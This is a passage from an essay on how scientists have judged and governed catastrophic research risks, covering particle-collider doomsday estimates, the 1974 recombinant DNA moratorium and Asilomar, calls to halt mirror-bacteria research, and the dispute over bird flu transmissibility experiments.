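| Moon, if it takes gold nuclei but low energies are enough (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
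| Moon, if iron is enough but it takes RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, if it takes both gold and RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | no limit | no limit |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. He argued that anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. He was confident that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Since people are normally averse to risk, he argued, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. Álvaro De Rújula, a CERN physicist who helped derive the supernova limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

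Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their own limit allowed for an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time. Jaffe and colleagues had written in their first version that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and declined to decide what limit would be acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the American government had already authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to it in April 2003.

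Kent based his own limit on British rules on nuclear waste, which treated an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. For a disaster that would kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a risk of about 10^-15 a year. He then added future generations. If the population is 10 billion for the next billion years and each person lives 100 years, extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives. That is about 10 million times as many lives, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

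The figure of 120 is much more persuasive than these two limits. It is calculated from only the population and the physicists' own number, whereas 10^-15 depends on treating one of the strictest safety rules as the general standard. Kent accepted that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but the laboratories would then have to argue that the benefits outweighed the risk, after telling the public that the risk was negligible. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that a natural danger doesn't entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

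### When the safety argument is wrong

Kent took the physicists' limits at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens if the argument behind a limit contains a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed. The chance of the first is the chance that the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. The second works the same way, and adding the two gives the total:

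P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report puts this at one in a billion, that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe would have a one in ten thousand chance if it were flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Better calculations within the same argument would barely reduce the total, which would still be about one in ten million even if P(X|A) fell to Mangano's 10^-40.

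A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics may be more reliable, although the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a serious error in a field they knew well. The supernova argument also has around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%.

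The safety case for RHIC did turn out to contain a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's long history is poor evidence of safety. They proposed a new upper limit on the risk from colliders, 10^-12 a year, based on how late the Earth formed. Ord and colleagues describe this as repairing an argument that RHIC had relied on for five years. But Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a fundamental error in the repair. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive any given period as one that formed early, so the Earth's age usually gives no information about the rate.

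The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the LHC's safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. Jaffe and colleagues had already given part of such an argument for RHIC when they pointed out that a flaw in the cosmic-ray evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. All four unlikely conditions would still have to hold for a disaster to happen. This seems a good reason to put the figure well below 0.15% if the flaw is in the astronomy. If the flaw is in the theory of quarks, the four conditions might be more likely than they look.

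Extra safety arguments help if they can fail independently. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the layered safety argument about black holes for this reason, but still wanted more analysis before the LHC started.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Ord and colleagues argue that giving this much weight to a one in ten million chance of error does not rule out every action. In their example, dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe how it might cause a disaster.

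Philosophers have a more general objection, known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow, by magic, with some enormous benefit. You think the chance of that is tiny, but if you go by expected value, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Threats work the same way, so *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks whether taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything that someone claims could cause a big enough disaster. Its answer for AI is that the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny, which critics of colliders can't say about theirs.

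Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that refusing to let very small chances of enormous outcomes decide what we do also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and are offered a swap that multiplies the number of lives by ten but lowers the chance of success by 1%. That looks like an improvement, and so does the next swap on the same terms. After 2,000 swaps you have about two chances in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise you save nobody. The paper calls anyone who prefers this to the certain rescue "reckless". It calls anyone who stops at some point "timid", and such a person must sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to accept that each swap is an improvement but deny that the whole series is one.

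One response, described in a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This defeats the mugger's argument, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and many experiments that each fall below it can together pose a risk well above it.

For colliders, the objection is strongest against Kent's limit of 10^-22. At that level the benefits are just as hard to calculate as the risks. Kent admitted that RHIC might have some tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives. The objection is much weaker against the figure of 120 expected deaths, which rests on a probability of one in 50 million. That is roughly an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and insurance and lotteries involve probabilities of about that size without creating paradoxes.

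### Who should review the experiment

The laboratories chose their own reviewers. Brookhaven's director appointed the RHIC panel, and CERN's management commissioned the 2008 LHC review from a group of five, four of them on its own staff. The three physicists behind the supernova limit also worked at CERN, which was planning similar collisions. People who want an experiment to go ahead are more likely to miss a flaw in the case for it, though this doesn't make their physics wrong. They also had reason to be careful, because they would have died with everyone else in a catastrophe, and they published their reasoning, which allowed Kent to criticise it, with financial support from CERN.

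Outsiders can't simply replace the physicists, since few people without a career in particle physics could check the calculations. A better arrangement would separate the two jobs that the RHIC reviewers at first combined, with physicists estimating the risk and a broader group, including risk specialists and representatives of the public, deciding how much risk is acceptable. Kent wanted society to agree on that limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the result.

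Someone also needs to challenge the physics in a safety review. Kent observed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that scientists doing ordinary research often drop an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, but that 1% is alarmingly high in a safety review. He therefore proposed a second team to look for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues recommended the same division, with the two teams repeatedly criticising each other's work.

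All of this takes time, and a laboratory with a finished machine has little reason to wait, so it is much easier to start early. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined the black-hole danger for a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy while the machine was still only a plan.

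## Two moratoria by researchers, on recombinant DNA and mirror life

The bomb and collider physicists checked for danger while their projects went ahead, but biologists have twice started with a moratorium, an agreed halt to a kind of work until stated conditions are met. In 1974 they halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, and resumed most of them about seven months later. Since 2024 many have agreed not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

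### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 joining DNA had become easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee met at MIT in April 1974. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, the members promptly agreed to ask all researchers to observe a temporary ban.

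Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think hard before adding other animal DNA to bacteria.

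The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Much of that research was their own, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" may be a little strong, but no serious breach has come to light. By contrast, Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 failed because of one laboratory in Paris.

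### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on recombinant DNA work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. They set out four levels of containment, to be matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk of each experiment.

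| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
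| High | Potentially severe disruption or disease | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less. The participants thought such strains could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but researchers had to test them before relying on them. The participants continued to defer some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

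Berg and his co-organisers acknowledged that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They wanted strict rules at the start and expected to revise them, and they thought many of the hazards might be smaller or less likely than people feared.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into binding guidelines for the work it paid for. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, which also influenced private companies. As scientists understood the risks better, NIH relaxed the rules and exempted some experiments from review (*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*). The European Molecular Biology Organization had a similar advisory role in Western Europe. Cassata and de Chadarevian think historians have neglected that role (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*,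 2025).

### Why the halt held

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little, because the reward for an experiment comes from publishing it. Most laboratories depended on public money, much of it from NIH in the United States, so defying the leaders of the field could have put a grant at risk.

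The halt was also limited. It covered two types of experiment, and the signatories had called for an international meeting early the next year, so even a scientist who thought the fears were silly could expect a decision within months. In 2012, influenza researchers similarly announced a pause of only 60 days.

At the time of the halt, there was almost no money to be made from recombinant DNA. Boyer helped found Genentech, the first major company built on the technology, in 1976, after the halt had ended. Researchers became less careful about following the rules once they could see a commercial product ahead. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The AI companies that pledged in 2026 to slow down have far more money at stake than any of these laboratories did.

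### Judges in their own case

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and they were deciding how much risk their neighbours would bear. The collider reviewers had the same conflict of interest. But the scientists at Asilomar did keep some experiments off limits, which suggests that self-interest didn't decide everything.

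The agenda was narrow as well. The organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons. They also left out other questions that people were asking at the time. *A Controversy On Tape* lists several, such as whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. A four-day meeting could probably not have settled more than laboratory safety, but weapons were a real danger, and the safety rules did not address them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states, came into effect a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

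Some members of the public did get a say later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents from outside the field studied it. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules like these did not hinder research around Boston and made it possible for the biotechnology industry to operate there. So the scientists may have had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

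In February 2025 a few hundred people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited ethicists and social scientists as well as biologists, and this time they put biological weapons on the programme. Groups of participants wrote short appeals, called entreaties, rather than a single set of rules, and each person chose which ones to sign. The participants kept the idea that scientists should speak up early, but by changing the guest list and agenda the organisers in effect admitted that critics of the 1975 conference had been partly right. One of the entreaties was about mirror life.

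### Mirror bacteria and the 2024 warning

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Scientists have made mirror versions of some proteins and short pieces of DNA, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) confirms that nobody has made a mirror organism.

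Some researchers wanted to create mirror cells, which might produce mirror molecules in quantity. These molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for work towards mirror cells.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published a paper in *Science* urging that nobody make mirror bacteria. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell, and several of her co-authors had also had this as a long-term goal, according to the announcement reproduced in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. People rarely campaign against their own projects, so their change of mind is some evidence that the argument is strong, though it would be stronger evidence if they had been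 close to achieving the goal.

Two of the researchers explain the danger in Think Global Health. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect or clear a mirror bacterium. An infection could then be fatal in an unusually wide range of species. Viruses and amoebae limit the growth of ordinary bacteria in soil and water, but most of them probably could not attack a mirror bacterium. A population that escaped might grow like an invasive species, infect animals and plants, and spread further from them, and nobody would have a way to remove it.

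The Asilomar solution would be to build mirror bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory. The two authors accept that this might prevent an accident, but argue that once anyone could build a mirror bacterium, someone who wanted to do harm could remove the safeguards relatively easily. Containment in 1975 depended on people who wanted it to work, and the organisers did not have to plan for people who wanted to defeat it because they had left weapons off the agenda.

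The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria still supported work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and on non-mirror synthetic cells. Researchers writing in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who think mirror bacteria are a rare exception.

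### From a warning to a funding ban

Support for the warning spread quickly. According to Think Global Health, all known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed the Asilomar entreaty against creating mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". At a conference in Paris in June 2025, the chair of the Institut Pasteur ethics committee went further and opposed any research to create it. A technical workshop in Manchester followed. The biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that making mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and then explains that preventing it is proving harder than it sounds.

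Researchers agree less than Glass's remark suggests. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2025 that some researchers thought calling for a moratorium was unwise before anyone had established that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. It also warned that a halt in one country might send scientists to another. In October 2025 more than 125 people attended a workshop run by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how to govern the science as it develops and did not debate whether such work should ever happen.

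Most of the disagreement is now about the steps that lead to a mirror bacterium. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) want the controversy over a ban to become a more careful public discussion of these earlier technologies. Slides presented to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, suggested preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome and perhaps monitoring purchases of mirror DNA.

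Ordinary synthetic cells are an even harder case. Making a living cell from non-living parts is a first step towards a mirror cell, and in January 2025 the Congressional Research Service described it as not yet possible. On 1 July 2026 Adamala's own team announced simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce, as Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. They are not mirror cells, and Adamala hesitates to call them alive. Adamala and her co-authors had said in 2024 that this kind of work should continue. Still, Adamala is one of the leading advocates of the halt, and her team's work has brought mirror cells somewhat closer.

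The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) concluded that synthetic cells in general do not create fundamentally new kinds of risk, and recommended coordinated and flexible oversight. It used the hypothetical case of a mirror microbe to show why governments may need to discuss a technology before it exists.

The White House went further with the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", or work that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, which could only be restricted by a new law, and it generally doesn't cover purely computational work. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026),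 a report on a Chinese news site, scientists were divided over the ban, and as of September no government had outlawed mirror-life research by statute.

There is probably still time to settle these questions. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., November 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years, the same range given in *Science* two years earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that AI will speed up the work, although current models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from. AI is improving so fast that the upper end of that range looks doubtful.

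### Does precaution forbid everything?

Campaigners against mirror life want to act on a threat that nobody can quantify. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but its versions differ greatly in strength. A weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to that, but it gives no criterion for when to stop. Strong versions forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe.

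The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Recombinant DNA experiments might have started an epidemic, but halting them might have delayed a treatment for cancer, so a strong version would have prohibited both the experiments and the halt. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the risks of a new technology much more readily than the risks of going without it. He objects to the principle as a general rule, but favours special precautions against catastrophes.

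This is a good objection. The Asilomar entreaty looks like a strong version because it also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror life. It avoids the contradiction only if its supporters can explain why the risk of making mirror bacteria should count for more than the risk of never making them. Two philosophers have proposed narrower principles that might explain why.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrows the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own this rule would be absurdly cautious, so Gardiner applies it only when four conditions hold: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept, and the feared outcomes are realistic.

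Mirror life meets the condition about probabilities, since the organism doesn't exist and its danger depends on how whole ecosystems would respond. Lethal infections across many species would be unacceptable. The gains also look small, because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell. The National Academies' hypothetical microbe would remove carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody has shown that it would work, and there are other ways to remove carbon. The gains would look much larger to someone who thought the microbe was the only way to prevent a climate disaster.

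The disputed condition is that the feared outcome be realistic. Each step in the warning relies on known biology, which makes the outcome much more than a bare possibility, and experiments suggest that immune systems respond poorly to mirror molecules. But nobody has tested the whole chain. A mirror bacterium might find too little food it could digest, or grow too slowly to overwhelm its hosts. Sceptics are right that the outcome is uncertain, but Gardiner's condition requires only a realistic possibility, and the warning seems to meet it.

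Recombinant DNA in 1974 does not meet Gardiner's test for using maximin, because the scientists cared very much about the gains. They expected the technique to "revolutionize" molecular biology. Maximin therefore would not have justified giving it up, but the scientists didn't need that justification because they only wanted to delay the work.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) fits a temporary halt better. Steel would have people first state how serious a harm, and how much evidence of it, is enough to justify a precaution. The precaution must then be consistent, meaning that the same standard does not also rule it out, and efficient, meaning that it has the smallest downsides of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

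The 1974 halt passes both tests fairly easily. Delaying a few experiments for some months posed no threat comparable to an epidemic, and the committee let most research continue. On mirror life, consistency depends on whether the halt could itself lead to catastrophe. It might if scientists avoided the subject and then had no defence when somebody built mirror bacteria in secret. But the *Science* paper calls for research on the risks to continue as long as it doesn't bring anyone closer to building the organism, which should answer most of this worry.

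Efficiency is harder to judge. A ban on all mirror chemistry would fail this test, because it would sacrifice medicines when a narrower ban would protect people just as well. A ban on only the finished organism would sacrifice very little, but it might come too late if the last step turns out to be easy. Restricting complete mirror genomes is probably the best compromise, because few medical uses seem to need one. Steel's tests are much less useful for ordinary synthetic cells, where the benefits are real and nobody knows how much each advance shortens the path to a mirror cell.

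### What the halts cost

The 1974 halt delayed some experiments by about seven months and others by longer. The guidelines that followed probably hindered research more, because for years researchers had to use special facilities for experiments that NIH later exempted. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted raising the alarm. But the first human insulin made by engineered bacteria still reached patients in 1982, and the biotechnology industry grew quickly.

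Scientists have so far given up even less by halting work on mirror life, only a distant ambition and a few million dollars of research. The 2024 *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* estimated that creating mirror life within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Because scientists have given up so little, the halt's success is weak evidence of whether the norm will hold when the work becomes cheap and somebody stands to profit. It is also much less clear than in 1974 how the halt would end. There is no date for a decision, and it may be hard to show convincingly that mirror bacteria are safe without making some.

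The halt on recombinant DNA research may have been justified even though the technology turned out to be far less dangerous than people feared. Opponents of later moratoria often treat that outcome as proof that the halt was a mistake, but the fair standard, as with the Trinity test, is what people knew at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people died because the delay held up treatments, and that an escaped organism would have killed a million. The halt was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an escape by more than one in 2,000. In 1974 nobody had the data to say confidently that it would not.

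The false alarm over recombinant DNA is still some reason to doubt the next warning, but a much weaker one than ten false alarms would be. The two cases also differ in how safely researchers can learn from mistakes. Researchers learned that recombinant DNA was fairly safe by doing the experiments under containment and relaxing the rules as the results came in. This approach was reasonable because most of the mistakes they feared would have been local, or at least treatable. If the 2024 warning is right, a single escaped mirror bacterium might cause harm that could be neither contained nor treated.

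## Bird flu experiments and disagreement among scientists

Most leading biologists accepted the halts on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, but influenza researchers have never agreed in the same way about experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They have argued since 2011 about whether the work is worth doing and how likely an altered virus is to escape and start a pandemic. Their published estimates of that chance differ by a factor of millions.

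By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that was contagious between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. The US government had helped to fund both projects. The researchers wanted to know which genetic changes would let H5N1 spread between mammals, so that health authorities could look for them in wild viruses.

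### The fight over publication and the two pauses

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the papers in full because it feared that the details would help someone build a weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* dates the controversy from the Malta talk, so some of the news was already out when the board made its recommendation.

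In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within a few months. One board member, Michael Imperiale, said the first version of Fouchier's paper had led members to believe, wrongly, that ferrets infected through the air also died.

In January 2012, an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* notes that the pause lasted more than eight months, and the researchers formally ended it in January 2013.

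The government began the second pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework that required a committee to review such proposals before NIH funded them. Applicants had to show that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. By early 2019 the committee had approved work in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing it.

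### Two estimates of the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the funding pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and tried to calculate the risk of an accidental pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a contagious flu virus would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

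Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. In a world of 7 billion people, that would be 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Their printed range is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number does not follow from their inputs. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

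When Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." A month later he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same American records and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

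| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an accidental infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier reduced the first number in several steps. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumed a rate below one per 70,000 people with access to such agents per year. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, experienced staff and other precautions, then cut it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for antiviral drugs. Multiplying the result by the ten people with access to the laboratory gives one infection in a million years.

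To estimate the chance of spread, he took the 5% to 60% range and divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. At the top of their ranges, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, and the two divisions by 100 account for a factor of 10,000 of that difference.

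In their 2015 *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They argued that a record of no infections does not show that the rate is close to zero. With none in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit at three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is only slightly below the original 0.2%. The division by ten was a guess, as Fouchier more or less admitted. Many of the workers in the records already had vaccines and drugs, so lowering the rate again to account for these counts their benefit twice. Based on clinical data, they thought treatment and vaccination would reduce contagiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

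Their best objection is that most of these protections work only if somebody notices the accident. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know that H5N1 had contaminated it. Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. Quarantine cannot help if nobody detects the escape, so even at 5% it could reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 20 at most, not Fouchier's factor of 100. As in the collider debate, the chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake is far higher than its final estimate of one in 33 billion.

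Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they listed. Their infection rate comes from ordinary high-containment laboratories, but Fouchier's had extra protections that must have reduced the risk somewhat. A virus that spreads well between ferrets may spread poorly between people. Nobody knows how many mild cases of H5N1 doctors have missed, so the true death rate could be well below 60%. Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of similar experiments had produced no recorded infections, although some people suspect that a laboratory accident caused a flu epidemic in 1977.

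Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories working for ten years. This gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. With a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. Fouchier objected in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified any different numbers for Fouchier's safety measures. With Fouchier's own chance of spread, the same calculation gives about one expected death, so the expected toll depends almost entirely on how likely an infected worker is to infect anyone else.

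The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later did a much longer study for the government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in American research of this kind would start a pandemic. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would imply for the whole country, but even the lower end is tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's estimate. Gryphon's estimate is probably the best of the three, although its upper end is 50 times its lower end.

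### Could safer research supply the benefits?

Supporters claim that the experiments help health authorities recognise dangerous wild viruses and decide which vaccines to prepare. CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified. The experiments also settled whether H5N1 could become contagious between mammals, which nobody could otherwise have known for certain.

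Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the bird flu experiments had improved public health. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus, so a list of warning signs can mislead. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known signs, and experts relying on that sign might have thought the virus less dangerous than it was. Governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before 2011 and, as far as the two could see, did not change their plans afterwards.

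Critics also noticed that Fouchier's view of the virus had changed. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. He may have been right, but that would weaken the case for the work, because a mutation that matters only in ferrets is a poor warning sign for people.

Fouchier also argued that nature produces a flu pandemic about every 30 years and is therefore much more dangerous than any laboratory. This supports the research only if it makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. If accidental and natural pandemics were equally bad, then on Gryphon's figures the research would have to prevent between about 0.06% and 3% of natural pandemics to offset the risk of accidents. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, with the 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under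 the funding pause, it would have to prevent between 5% and 45%. Both ranges should be higher, because an escaped H5N1 could be much deadlier than a typical pandemic flu.

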